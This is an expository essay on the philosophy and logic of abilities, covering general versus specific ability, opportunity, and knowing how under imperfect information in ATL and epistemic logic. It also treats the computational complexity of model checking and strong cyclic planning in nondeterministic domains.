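### How far a general ability reaches

*On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) describes four imaginary people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Among them, Marvin needs a particular song, while Margot can use any music. When no music is playing, all four lack the opportunity to use their ability, yet Margot's still covers far more circumstances than Marvin's. Kittle concludes that an ability can be general in two independent ways. Someone may have it without a present opportunity to use it, and it may cover a wide range of circumstances.

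On this view, "can memorise a pack of cards" does not describe a definite ability until we specify the circumstances for judging it. We can't always assume normal circumstances. Memory competitions, for example, usually take place in near silence, where all four would fail.

Adding circumstances to an ability claim can make it stronger or weaker. If Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds, she can presumably drive. If Dan can drive on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic, it doesn't follow that he can drive in the ordinary sense. Kittle accepts that a mediocre tennis player has the ability to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. This seems right, since someone who has never played might lack even that ability, but it would be misleading to leave the champion's condition out of the claim.

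An agent can have a global ability without having the local ability in every circumstance. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, describes Sally, who can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. An agent can also have a local ability without the global one. Whittle imagines someone who reliably clears a five-foot bar in one fortunate set of circumstances but fails in nearly all others.

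### One player in five situations

The table shows in which of five situations the tennis player, here named Ruth, has the specific ability to serve. A serve counts only if it lands in the service box.

| Situation | Has racquet, ball and court | Wrist | Can serve here and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Her own court, still air | yes | sound | yes |
| 2. An indoor court, borrowed racquet | yes | sound | yes |
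| 3. Her own court, strong wind | yes | sound | no |
| 4. Her own court, still air | yes | sprained | no |
| 5. At home | no | sound | no |

Several general claims are compatible with these entries, and the table supports them to different degrees:

- "Ruth can serve when she is fit, equipped and out of the wind" fits situations 1 and 2, the only ones that meet the description. Two situations are not many, but nothing in the table counts against the claim.
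- "Ruth can serve whenever she is fit and equipped" is false if "whenever" allows no exceptions, because of situation 3. If it allows some, the claim depends on how common strong wind is and how many failures we tolerate.
- "Ruth can serve only with her own racquet" is false, because of situation 2.
- "Ruth can serve", without qualification, could mean any of several things. That she can serve in two situations out of five tells us little, because the list could have contained more evenings at home. A hundred more would reduce the share to 2 in 105 without making her a worse player.

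Ruth lacks the narrow ability to serve in still air only in situation 4, because that is the only situation in which her body has changed. In situations 3 and 5, she lacks the specific ability for external reasons.

The table specifies what Ruth can do, but in practice we have to infer this from evidence. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (Troquard 2021) develops a logic for this problem. Its models resemble a system's running log, in which each state records confirmations and disconfirmations of an agent's ability to bring something about. The logic concerns whether an agent is *deemed* able, which is not the same as being able.

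### Context and opportunity

On Lewis and Kratzer's view, context determines which facts we hold fixed when we judge what someone "can" do. Suppose somebody has stolen Jane's bike. "Jane can ride her bike" is then true if a friend wants to know whether she ever learnt to cycle, and false if the friend wants to know how she will get home tonight. This view has the advantage that one meaning of "can" covers both general and specific ability.

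The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to contextualism as a theory of abilities themselves. A person's abilities seem to be facts about that person, and it is implausible that she gains or loses them when other people change the topic of conversation.

We can reply by building on Jaster's comparison with the word "tall". A small boy may be tall compared with his friends but not tall enough to reach a window sill. "He is tall" can therefore be true in one conversation and false in another, though his height is the same in both. Similarly, Jane has the ability to ride given her strength and balance, but lacks it given the theft, whatever anyone is talking about. Context only determines which of these two abilities "can" refers to.

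I think this reply succeeds, but it turns contextualism into a theory of the word "can" and leaves open which ability matters for a given purpose. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described an agent who acts by choice while an intervener stands ready to alter the agent's brain at the first sign of a different choice. The agent lacks the specific ability to do otherwise but arguably keeps the general one. The case may be a counterexample to the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. That depends on which ability the principle requires, and we need an argument about responsibility to decide it.

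On a different view, Jane's ability stays the same and the theft removes her opportunity. J. L. Austin distinguished three uses of "can", which ascribe an ability, an opportunity, or both. Kittle notes that "able" has the same three uses. For example, a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if they couldn't fill in the form correctly, because "able" here ascribes only an opportunity.

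The boundary of an opportunity is unclear. Jaster asks whether a broken leg takes away an opportunity or only prevents someone from using it, and whether a golfer has the opportunity to hole a putt when an unseen bump will turn the ball aside. She answers that context determines which facts count as external and how many of them to include. If she is right, appealing to opportunity doesn't avoid the contextualist's question, even though whether a situation supplies a bike seems independent of speakers. The appeal does separate two kinds of obstacle.

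What an agent can do "here and now" still depends on which facts we hold fixed. Suppose a swimmer stays out of the water because she doesn't want to get her hair wet. If we hold every fact fixed, including her reluctance, Jaster's definition implies that she can't swim on this occasion, because she never forms the intention. People would normally say that she could have swum but didn't feel like it. Jaster concludes that claims about specific ability usually don't hold the agent's motivation fixed.

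She also proposes comparing abilities by how specific they are. One ability is more specific than another if it holds fixed every kind of fact that the other does, and at least one more. The ability to sing on stage with a famous singer in the audience is more specific than the ability to sing on stage. But the ability to do a handstand with a broken arm is neither more nor less specific than the ability to do one while drunk on a stage, because neither list of conditions contains the other.

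### Which comes first

The new dispositionalists, including Fara and Vihvelin, explain abilities as dispositions or bundles of dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of their theories arguably treat general ability as basic and specific ability as general ability plus something more, such as an opportunity. This fits the case of Ruth at home, who has the general ability and lacks only a racquet, a ball and a court.

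Whittle's high jumper is a harder case for the dispositionalist. The jumper can clear the bar in one set of circumstances but has no ability that extends much beyond them. In a similar example from Jaster, a child can light a firecracker now with an unusually easy lighter, but would fail with most other lighters. A dispositionalist could answer that both have general abilities, but very local ones. This answer requires Kittle's point that an ability can be general without being wide.

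John Maier's *Ability, modality, and genericity* (2018) defines having an ability as generally having the option, where an option is an act open to an agent at a particular time. "Generally" allows exceptions, as in "cats have four legs", which is true although some cats have three. A tennis player can therefore have the general ability to serve although a strong wind sometimes takes away the option.

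Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, set out the two principles that govern options in Maier's later book: whatever is an option is possible, and whatever an agent actually does was an option. Maier doesn't define options in terms of possible worlds. Like abilities in Kenny's examples, options do not obey Distribution.

Kikkert and Vetter think these claims fit together badly. A player's dart lands on an exact point on the board, and by the second principle, hitting that point was already an option. But options are supposed to be the familiar things people deliberate about, and no player could sensibly have deliberated about hitting that exact point. Kikkert and Vetter also ask why a theory should explain abilities in terms of options but leave options unexplained.

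A separate objection is that someone can have a general ability without generally being in a position to exercise it. Schwarz, in *General ability as generic ability?*, considers a pianist locked in a cell without a piano. The pianist still has the general ability to play, and a pianist may have this ability even if there usually isn't a piano around. Similarly, the extra evenings in Ruth's table make it rarer for her to be in a position to serve, but they don't change her general ability.

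Schwarz argues against Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, who also derive general ability from specific ability. They reply that "generally" covers only situations that meet the external requirements. Their example is "George makes great ratatouille", which doesn't seem to be about days when he has no aubergines. Schwarz answers that the sentence means that when George makes ratatouille, it is normally great. It isn't about every day when George has the ingredients and a stove, since he may cook something else on most of those days. The example therefore doesn't show that "generally" can be restricted to situations with a piano.

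I find this objection convincing against the claim that the word "generally" is enough on its own, but it doesn't show that specific ability can't come first. A theorist could stipulate that only situations with a piano count, but would then need a way to separate external requirements from internal ones, which is again the distinction between opportunity and ability.

Jaster avoids choosing a side by treating general and specific abilities as success rates that differ in which facts we hold fixed and how high the rate must be. We can think of a general ability as many possible situations in which the agent intends to act and succeeds. None of these situations has to be actual, so someone who never comes across a piano again can still have the ability to play one. But we must still decide whether possible situations without a piano count toward the success rate.

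### Operators for opportunity and resources

A logic can represent ability and opportunity separately by giving each its own operator. *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents* (van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, 1998) does this in KARO, a framework for artificial agents named after knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. KARO developed a line of work that included *A Logic of Capabilities* (1993), in which the same three logicians added abilities to a language for knowledge and action. In that earlier logic, equivalent actions have equivalent results, and an agent able to do one is able to do the other.

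Ability in KARO concerns actions, such as serving, whereas Able φ concerns results, such as the ball landing in the box. In a simplified notation, let A mean that an agent is able to serve and O that she has the opportunity. Specific ability is then A ∧ O. Ruth has both on her own court in still air, with an uninjured wrist. At home she has A without O, and a complete beginner with a racquet on an empty court has O without A. A single operator for specific ability would be false of both Ruth at home and the beginner, so it would not distinguish Ruth's need for equipment from the beginner's need for lessons. This notation does not represent whether agents know what their actions lead to.

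The notation does not settle the unclear cases, so whoever builds the model has to choose how to describe them. In strong wind, for example, we could say that Ruth lacks the opportunity for a proper serve, or that she has an opportunity but lacks the ability to serve in wind.

Bílková, Greco and colleagues (2016), in *The Logic of Resources and Capabilities*, describe circumstances through what the agent possesses. They designed their logic for organisations, whose success depends on acquiring and using resources. For a resource *r*, let P*r* mean that the agent possesses *r*, and let *r* ▷ φ mean that whenever the agent possesses *r*, they are capable of using it to bring about φ. An axiom connects the two with ability:

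(P*r* ∧ *r* ▷ φ) → Able φ

Let *r* be a racquet, a ball and the use of a court, and let φ be "the ball lands in the service box". When Ruth is at home on a still day, *r* ▷ φ is true of her but P*r* is not. Once she gets *r*, the axiom implies Able φ. In strong wind she has *r* but can't bring about φ, so *r* ▷ φ must be false there. The logic therefore makes ability depend on possessions, but other circumstances affect what the agent can do with them.

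Resources can also run out. Suppose Ruth has one ball and nobody to return it. She can serve it to the left or to the right, but not both. So *r* ▷ φ and *r* ▷ ψ do not imply *r* ▷ (φ ∧ ψ). A more widely applicable principle requires two copies of the resource, written *r* · *r*, to achieve φ ∧ ψ. Using resources together may achieve more than using them in turn. For example, burning a critical mass of fuel at once may produce a temperature that burning it in two batches would not.

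In this logic, a combination of resources is at least as powerful as each of its parts, so an extra possession never takes away an ability. This is plausible for money, since two 50-euro notes can buy whatever one can. But the logic can't describe a possession that gets in the way, such as a heavy suitcase that Ruth has to hold while she serves. Bílková and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for chemical reactions, where a compound may lack some of the powers of its components.

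They also adopt an axiom that includes Distribution, the principle about "or" that Kenny rejected:

Able(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (Able φ ∨ Able ψ)

The axiom follows from treating ability as a normal possibility operator, and the proofs about the logic's algebraic models use this property. This is a mathematical reason for the axiom, but it doesn't answer Kenny's card example.

The corresponding principle for ▷, that *r* ▷ (φ ∨ ψ) implies *r* ▷ φ or *r* ▷ ψ, is only an optional addition. We can therefore say that someone with a face-down pack is capable of using it to pick a card that is red or black, without saying that they are capable of using it to pick a red one or capable of using it to pick a black one. But the conclusion returns as soon as they hold the pack:

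1. P(pack), since the person holds it.
2. pack ▷ (red ∨ black), since every card is one or the other.
3. Able(red ∨ black), by the axiom connecting possession with ability.
4. Able red ∨ Able black, by the axiom about "or".

The logic is intuitionistic, so a proof of "φ or ψ" from the axioms alone must yield a proof of φ or a proof of ψ. This does not block the argument, because "red or black" comes from a premise about the pack. To agree with Kenny, we would have to reject the step from line 3 to line 4. The person holding the pack has every object the task requires and lacks only information about which cards are red.

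## Ability and knowing which action to take

The person in front of the safe also lacks only information, and without it their chance of opening the safe is 3 in 10,000.

A smaller lock makes the problem easier to see. Suppose there are three possible codes and the person gets one attempt.

| | Code is 111 | Code is 222 | Code is 333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 111 | open | shut | shut |
| Enter 222 | shut | open | shut |
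| Enter 333 | shut | shut | open |

Every column contains "open", so for each possible code there is an entry that opens the safe. But no row has "open" in every column, so no single entry works for all the codes. A table for the original safe would have 10,000 columns. Each row would be a way of using the three attempts, and at most three of its cells would contain "open".

The person may know the whole table without knowing which column they are in. Let K mean "the agent knows that". Logicians count Kφ as true when φ is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Two claims about the safe then differ only in the order of "every situation" and "some entry":

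- K∃*x*(*x* opens the safe): in every situation the person cannot rule out, some entry opens the safe.
- ∃*x*K(*x* opens the safe): some entry opens the safe in every situation the person cannot rule out.

The first claim is true and the second is false. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. The second claim implies the first, because if one entry works in every situation, then each situation has an entry that works. *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How* (2022) has the same two conditions in a logic of knowing how to resolve a question, and they are equivalent when the question has at most one possible resolution. Likewise, the two claims about the safe would be equivalent if it had only one button.

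Moore used the *de re* order to define "can": an agent can achieve φ if there is an action that the agent knows will result in φ. This definition needs a restriction on how the agent identifies the action, since even people who don't know the safe's code know that entering it would open the safe. According to Munindar Singh's chapter *Know-How*, Moore required the agent to know a rigid designator for the action, a name that picks out the same thing in every possible world. "Entering 7304" is a rigid designator, but "entering the safe's code" is not, because the safe has different codes in different worlds.

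The agent must have the information herself. Schwarz observes that "if the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" sounds just as false as "Maisy can open the safe", even though the speaker has supplied the number.

### Uniform strategies

A uniform strategy is a plan that prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. "Enter whichever code is right" is not uniform for the person at the safe, because it prescribes 7304 in one situation and 1958 in another, and the person cannot tell the two apart. ATL with full information allows this plan, so in that logic the person is able to open the safe.

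The person at the safe still counts as able to open it if we require a uniform strategy, because "enter 7304, whatever the situation" is uniform and the code happens to be 7304. We also have to specify where the strategy must succeed. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) compare two versions of ATL with uniform strategies. The objective version requires a group's strategy to succeed from the current state, while the subjective version requires it to succeed from every state that some member of the group considers possible. The person is able to open the safe only on the objective version, because "enter 7304" fails in the other 9,999 situations.

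Adding "the agent knows that" to the objective version does not help either. In each of the 10,000 situations some constant plan works, so the person knows that they have a uniform strategy that works. Fervari and colleagues credit this point to Wojciech Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes, who proposed a stronger, "constructive" kind of knowledge in 2007. Yanjing Wang's survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) explains that, in general, adding a knowledge operator to ATL expresses K∃*x*, whereas knowing how requires ∃*x*K.

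One solution is to give know-how its own operator, as Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, do. For one agent and one move, let *w* ~ *v* mean that the agent cannot tell *w* from *v*, and let *v* →ₐ *u* mean that *u* may result if the agent performs action *a* in *v*. Able φ again means that some action guarantees φ, whether or not the agent knows which. The truth condition for the new operator is:

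- Hφ, "the agent knows how to achieve φ", is true at *w* if and only if there is an action *a* such that, for every *v* with *w* ~ *v* and every *u* with *v* →ₐ *u*, φ is true at *u*.

Hφ implies K Able φ, which implies Able φ, but neither converse holds. The table shows this for a safe whose lock is in fact sound.

| What the person knows | Able(open) | K Able(open) | H(open) |
|---|---|---|---|
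| the code, and that the lock is sound | true | true | true |
| that the lock is sound, but not the code | true | true | false |
| neither | true | false | false |

An agent can know how to do something without knowing which situation it is in. For example, if the manufacturer gave every safe of this type the master code 0000, someone who knows this can open the safe without knowing the owner's code.

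Stit theory can express the same distinction by changing the order of its operators. K◇[stit]φ means that the agent knows it is possible for them to see to it that φ, and ◇K[stit]φ means that it is possible for them to do so knowingly. The person could open the safe by entering 7304, but they would not do so knowingly, because the same entry fails in situations they cannot rule out. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) defines knowing how as knowing, before one chooses, that one could knowingly bring about the result.

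### A note with the code

Now suppose the code is written on a note in a drawer, and the person knows this. There is still no particular code that they know opens the safe, but they have a plan, which is to read the note and then enter the code on it.

To cover such plans, Fervari and colleagues sort situations into classes, each containing situations the agent cannot tell apart. A strategy assigns actions to some of these classes, and the agent must be able to perform the assigned action in every situation in the class. The strategy ends when it reaches a class with no assigned action. The agent knows how to achieve φ if some strategy meets two conditions:

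1. Wherever the strategy may end when it starts from the agent's present class, φ is true in every situation in the final class.
2. Every way of carrying out the strategy ends after finitely many moves.

At the start, all 10,000 situations are in one class, and the strategy assigns "read the note" to it. Reading the note leads to one of 10,000 new classes, each with a single code. The strategy assigns "enter 7304" to one of these, "enter 1958" to another, and so on. Every branch ends with the safe open after two moves, so the person already knows how to open the safe, although they don't yet know which code they will enter.

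If the person doesn't know whether there is a note, the plan fails, because in some situations there is nothing to read. It also fails if the code on the note may be out of date. If the note lists three codes, one of which is right, the person can still be sure of opening the safe, because they have three attempts. With five codes, their chance is three in five.

In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985), Moore observed that most work on planning assumed complete knowledge. An agent with incomplete knowledge, such as the one facing the two doors, needs certain information to carry out a plan, but not always at the start. To carry out "if α, do *c*, otherwise do *d*", it does not need to know whether α is true until it reaches that step. Leora Morgenstern extended the theory in 1987 to plans that include asking other people, so the agent could telephone the owner instead of reading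 the note.

In an example from Fervari and colleagues, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has a certain allergy. If the patient doesn't have it, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If the patient does, surgery will cure the pain but pills may not. The doctor knows that some treatment would work, but not which one. With a test for the allergy, the doctor would also know how to cure the patient.

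In this logic, anyone who knows how to come to know how to achieve φ already knows how to achieve φ, because they can carry out the two strategies in turn. Kenny rejected a similar principle with the example of the applicant to a German department. The applicant does know how to end up speaking German eventually, by taking the course. Fervari and colleagues accept that their principle is doubtful for skills such as swimming, for much the same reason Kenny gave.

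A plan that gathers information also depends on memory. If the note is in another room and the person forgets the code on the way back, she again can't tell the 10,000 situations apart when she reaches the keypad. Naumov and Tao describe an agent who can choose which of two identical-looking forks to go to. At one fork the left road leads to prosperity, and at the other the right road does. If she doesn't remember which fork she chose, she arrives knowing that one of the roads leads to prosperity but not which one.

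Even without a note, an agent's memory can affect whether they are able to open the safe. Suppose the safe allows unlimited attempts and the keypad looks the same after each failure. Someone who remembers which codes they have tried can open the safe within 10,000 attempts. Someone with no memory cannot, because a uniform strategy without memory prescribes the same code every time.

### Knowledge spread over a group

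Suppose Ann knows the first two digits of a safe's four-digit code and Bob knows the last two, but only Ann can reach the keypad. Each of them alone can narrow the code to 100 possibilities. Naumov and Tao judge a group by its distributed knowledge, meaning the group can tell two situations apart if any of its members can. Only one code fits what Ann and Bob know between them, so as a group they know how to open the safe.

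This is reasonable if Bob can tell Ann his digits, as members of an expert panel would. If they cannot communicate, it overstates what they can do. The result is different in the subjective version of ATL, because each member's strategy must be uniform for that member. Ann would have to enter the same code in all 100 situations that look alike to her, and that code is right in only one of them.

*Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends distributed know-how to plans with several steps. If one mathematician knows how to prove a lemma and another knows how to prove a theorem from it, together they know how to prove the theorem. In Naumov and Tao's one-move logic, if one group knows how to achieve φ → ψ and another group with no members in common knows how to achieve φ, together they know how to achieve ψ. Liu and Wang find that this principle fails for plans with several steps,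 because one result may no longer hold by the time the other comes about.

### The computational price

Model checking means computing whether a formula is true at a state of a given model. With full information, an algorithm can work backwards from the goal and choose an action for each state separately. Uniformity requires the agent to choose the same action in states that look the same to it, so the choices are no longer separate, and an action that is right in one of these states may be wrong in another. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that simple backward algorithms do not carry over to uniform strategies, and that finding such strategies is hard in practice as well as in theory.

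*The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) gives these results for ATL:

| | Full information | Imperfect information |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | polynomial time | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Perfect memory | polynomial time | undecidable |

Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NP. One such question is whether any plan passes a given test, when checking a proposed plan is easy. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in Δ₂ᴾ.

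"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, they construct a game with three agents in which the first two can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts.

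The third agent's choices make the game branch, and different branches represent different cells of the machine's tape. Some branches look the same to agent 1, and others look the same to agent 2. Each agent must act the same way in branches it can't tell apart, so the two agents can avoid the error state only by passing information from cell to cell exactly as the machine would. An algorithm that could always determine what the two agents can guarantee could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

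The proof uses a team whose members have different information. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that the problem is decidable if all members have the same information, so there is an algorithm for a single person with a perfect memory, such as the reader of the note. It is also decidable if the agents form a hierarchy in which each observes at least as much as those below. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, found that the problem is also decidable if memory has a fixed limit, and is then no harder than with no memory at all. But if strategies may use any finite amount of memory, the problem is undecidable with three or more players.

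The results in the table measure difficulty against the length of a complete list of states, which can be far longer than a description of the system. Each extra digit on the keypad multiplies the number of possible codes by ten but adds very little to the description. He and colleagues measure difficulty against the length of the description. They find that model checking ATL for uniform strategies without memory is complete for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, a class like Δ₂ᴾ except that the free answers may concern plans of exponential size. The subjective version, which excludes lucky entries at the safe, is this hard even for a single move, whereas the objective version for a single move needs only polynomial space.

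Some negative answers are easy to establish by checking whether the agent could guarantee the result with full information. If it could not, no uniform strategy will guarantee the result either, because every uniform strategy is also a strategy in the ordinary sense.

*Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) studies formulas that are true when a group has a strategy that achieves φ with at least a given probability, rather than one that guarantees φ. For deterministic strategies without memory, these formulas are no harder to check than the ordinary ones. If somebody sets the code at random and the keypad displays the number of attempts left, a person with no memory can succeed with probability 0.0003 by assigning a different code to each number. Without the display, they would enter the same code three times, and the probability would fall to 0.0001.

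### Reliable success without knowing how

Suppose a clerk has opened the same safe every morning for years. The clerk cannot state the code and sincerely believes they have forgotten it, but whenever they stand at the keypad, their fingers enter 7304. Most people would say that the clerk can open the safe. Yet there is no action that the clerk knows, in the ordinary sense, will open it.

If the clerk knew their habit was reliable, they could plan to "let my fingers do it", and they would know that this action works. But the clerk has no such belief, so the example counts against making ordinary knowledge a condition of every ability.

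Singh points out that Moore and others studied the knowledge an agent needs to execute plans, not know-how as such. *Know-How* takes up Gilbert Ryle's view that people can act intelligently without first considering rules. It defines ability using a tree of actions, from which the agent selects a branch as events unfold. For example, a sailor may first head for the equator and then set the sails according to the wind. The agent does not have to represent the tree to itself. The chapter says an agent has "raw ability" if the right actions are available, so the person who doesn't know the code has it too. Know-how also requires that the agent be able to choose those actions, as the clerk can.

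The formal definition of H can allow for the clerk if we reinterpret *w* ~ *v* to mean that everything that guides the agent's actions is the same in *w* and *v*, whether or not the agent could report it. Years of practice with a different code would have left the clerk with a different habit, so the clerk's class contains only situations in which the code is 7304. The clerk then has a uniform strategy that works in all of them.

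The person who dreamt that the code was 7304 does not. They could have had the same dream if the code had been different, so entering 7304 fails in most of the situations in their class. The conditional analysis misses this difference, because both the clerk and the dreamer would succeed if they tried.

This interpretation suits ability better, but K then no longer stands for ordinary knowledge. In Naumov and Tao's logic, Hφ implies KHφ, so anyone who knows how to do something also knows that they know how, whereas the clerk is convinced that they don't know how.

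Ordinary knowledge still matters when people decide what to do or judge what others ought to have done, as in the case of the guard who could not have found out the vault code. A planner that doubts its own habits has a similar problem, because it leaves them out of its plans even if they would work.

For other claims about ability, it doesn't matter whether the agent knows that an action fits the description. In Schwarz's example, Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he cannot decide to run at exactly that average speed. Another of his examples can be understood either way. Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. In one sense he can play Eddie's favourite piece, but if Eddie asks for it by that description, somebody will have to tell Charley the title.

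## Ability and search over a world model

People often have to work out how to reach a goal before they can act, and computers can do the same by search. Search, also called planning, uses a world model to compute which actions lead to a goal. A world model represents which states follow from which actions. In *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026), the world model predicts the next state and the agent selects the action.

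If a search finds a way to bring about φ, it doesn't always follow that the agent can bring about φ. Whether it does depends on what kind of plan the search found and on how the model and the search are related to the agent.

Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, describe planning for agents that always see which state they are in but cannot always predict what an action will do. The planner takes in:

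- a finite set of states, including an initial state and at least one goal state,
- the actions available in each state,
- the set of states that may result from each action in each state.

A planner returns a policy, which assigns actions to states, or reports that it found none. A fixed list of actions would be enough if every action had only one possible result, but a policy is more useful when the right next step depends on what has happened so far. The planner's input is usually a compact description of facts that may be true or false and how each action changes them. Twenty such facts allow about a million states.

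### A door that sticks

Suppose someone outside a building wants to get in. The door sometimes sticks, and pushing a stuck door may or may not free it.

| State | Only action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| *s0*: outside | walk to the door | *s1* or *s2* |
| *s1*: at the door, which moves freely | open it and go in | goal |
| *s2*: at the door, which is stuck | push | goal or *s2* |

There is only one policy to consider, because each state has only one action. Whether it counts as a solution depends on the kind of plan we want. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds:

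- A weak plan has a chance of reaching the goal.
- A strong plan always reaches the goal.
- A strong cyclic plan may go round in circles, but at every point it still has a chance of reaching the goal, and it never ends anywhere else.

A planner can look for weak and strong plans by working backwards. It starts with a set *Z* that contains only the goal and repeatedly adds states to it. For a weak plan, it adds a state if some action in that state may lead into *Z*. For a strong plan, it adds a state only if some action in that state has all its possible results in *Z*.

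| Step | *Z* for a weak plan | *Z* for a strong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | goal | goal |
| 1 | goal, *s1*, *s2* | goal, *s1* |
| 2 | goal, *s1*, *s2*, *s0* | goal, *s1* |

Opening a free door has only one result, so *s1* enters both sets. Pushing may leave the door stuck, so *s2* enters only the first. At the second step, *s0* enters only the first set, because walking to the door may lead to *s2*. There is therefore a weak plan from *s0* but no strong plan.

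To find strong cyclic plans, the algorithm in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) first adds states by the rule for strong plans. When that rule adds nothing more, the algorithm adds states by the rule for weak plans, then prunes actions that may lead outside the enlarged set. In our example, the strong rule stops at the goal and *s1*. The weak rule then adds *s0* and *s2*. Every result of walking and pushing is now inside the set, so the algorithm prunes nothing, and the policy is a strong cyclic plan.

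Pruning matters if a push can also break the handle and shut the person out for good. Pushing may then lead outside the set, so the algorithm removes that action and then *s2*. Walking to the door may lead to *s2*, so the algorithm removes *s0* too. There is no longer a strong cyclic plan, although the weak plan remains.

### Three answers to "can they get in?"

Each kind of plan corresponds to a reading of "can":

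| Kind of plan | Exists from *s0*? | Reading of "they can get in" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | yes | It is possible that they get in, as with ◇. |
| Strong | no | They can guarantee that they get in, as on Brown's definition, but over several moves. |
| Strong cyclic | yes | They will get in if they keep trying and retries eventually succeed. |

The last reading relies on an assumption called fairness. In Rodriguez and colleagues' version for strong cyclic plans, every possible outcome of an action eventually occurs if the agent keeps repeating the action in the same state. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) notes that a strong cyclic policy then almost surely reaches the goal. For example, if each push independently frees the door with probability 0.1, the probability that it is still stuck after 50 pushes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. More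 pushes reduce it further, but no fixed number reduces it to zero.

Fairness is reasonable when the outcome depends on chance. But someone leaning on the door from inside may keep it shut however often the person pushes. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong plans as winning strategies against an adversary, and strong cyclic plans as winning strategies against nature.

Sometimes repeating an action achieves a goal only if the agent does not undo its own progress. Suppose an agent takes an unknown number of blocks off a pile at each step. The pile will eventually be empty if the agent keeps doing this and adds blocks only finitely often, but it may never be empty if the agent keeps adding more. Rodriguez and colleagues built a planner that accepts explicit conditional assumptions of this kind and can combine them with adversarial outcomes.

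Having a strong cyclic plan resembles having an ability under the conditional analysis, on which an agent can do what they would succeed in doing if they tried. But it requires no minimum success rate for a single attempt. A novice who hits the bullseye once in 1,000 throws has a strong cyclic plan for hitting it, which is to keep throwing. A limit on attempts, like the one on the safe, rules out such a plan.

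### Model checking is the same computation

The ATL formula ⟨C⟩ eventually φ is true when the group *C* has strategies that lead to φ whatever the others do. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, explain how an algorithm finds the states where it is true. The algorithm starts with the states where φ is true and repeatedly adds the "controllable predecessors" of the current set *Z*:

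- CPre(*C*, *Z*) is the set of states where *C* has a joint action whose every possible result is in *Z*.

The computation stops when there are no more states to add. This is the backward computation for strong plans. If we treat the environment as a second agent that chooses the results of actions, ⟨person⟩ eventually (inside) is false at *s0*. If *C* also includes the environment, one favourable result is enough, and the computation becomes the one for weak plans. So ⟨person, environment⟩ eventually (inside) is true at *s0*.

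Unlike an ATL strategy, a planner's policy cannot depend on earlier states. Laroussinie and colleagues note that this makes no difference with full information, because if some strategy makes an ATL formula of this kind true, a memoryless strategy does too.

Strong cyclic plans are harder to express in ATL. The formula ⟨person⟩ always ⟨person, environment⟩ eventually (inside) means that the person can keep it possible forever that they get in, but it can be true when there is no strong cyclic plan. Suppose the only way in is to pull a rusty lever that either opens the door or jams it for good. The formula is true because the person can wait forever without pulling the lever. There is no strong cyclic plan, because waiting never gets them in and pulling the lever may shut them out. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) instead uses temporal logic to state what a plan itself must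 satisfy, and finds such plans by model checking.

The algorithm for ATL takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the number of transitions in the model. The door example has six transitions, including one for staying inside. The algorithm takes little time relative to the size of a model that lists every transition, but the list can be very long. With 20 agents who each have two actions, a single state has more than a million joint actions. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that the model-checking problem is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, a class one level above Δ₂ᴾ, when the model describes transitions by formulas instead of listing them and the number of agents is not fixed. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) reports that for one compact modelling language the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time.

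### Where search and ability part

A strong plan establishes that some policy guarantees the goal in the model, while an ability claim is about what the agent can bring about in its actual situation. One can be true without the other in several ways.

*The model may be wrong.* If the door is locked and not just stuck, the person may have a plan that is strong cyclic in the model and still push forever. A model can also contain obstacles that never occur, so that a planner finds no strong plan for an outcome the agent could in fact guarantee.

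In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that planned shortest paths through a maze of 625 states, using an incomplete model it had learnt from experience. When they placed a key and a door where the model had passed an accuracy test, the agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and unlock the door. When they placed a pen and paper where the model had failed the test, the agent often got stuck in loops.

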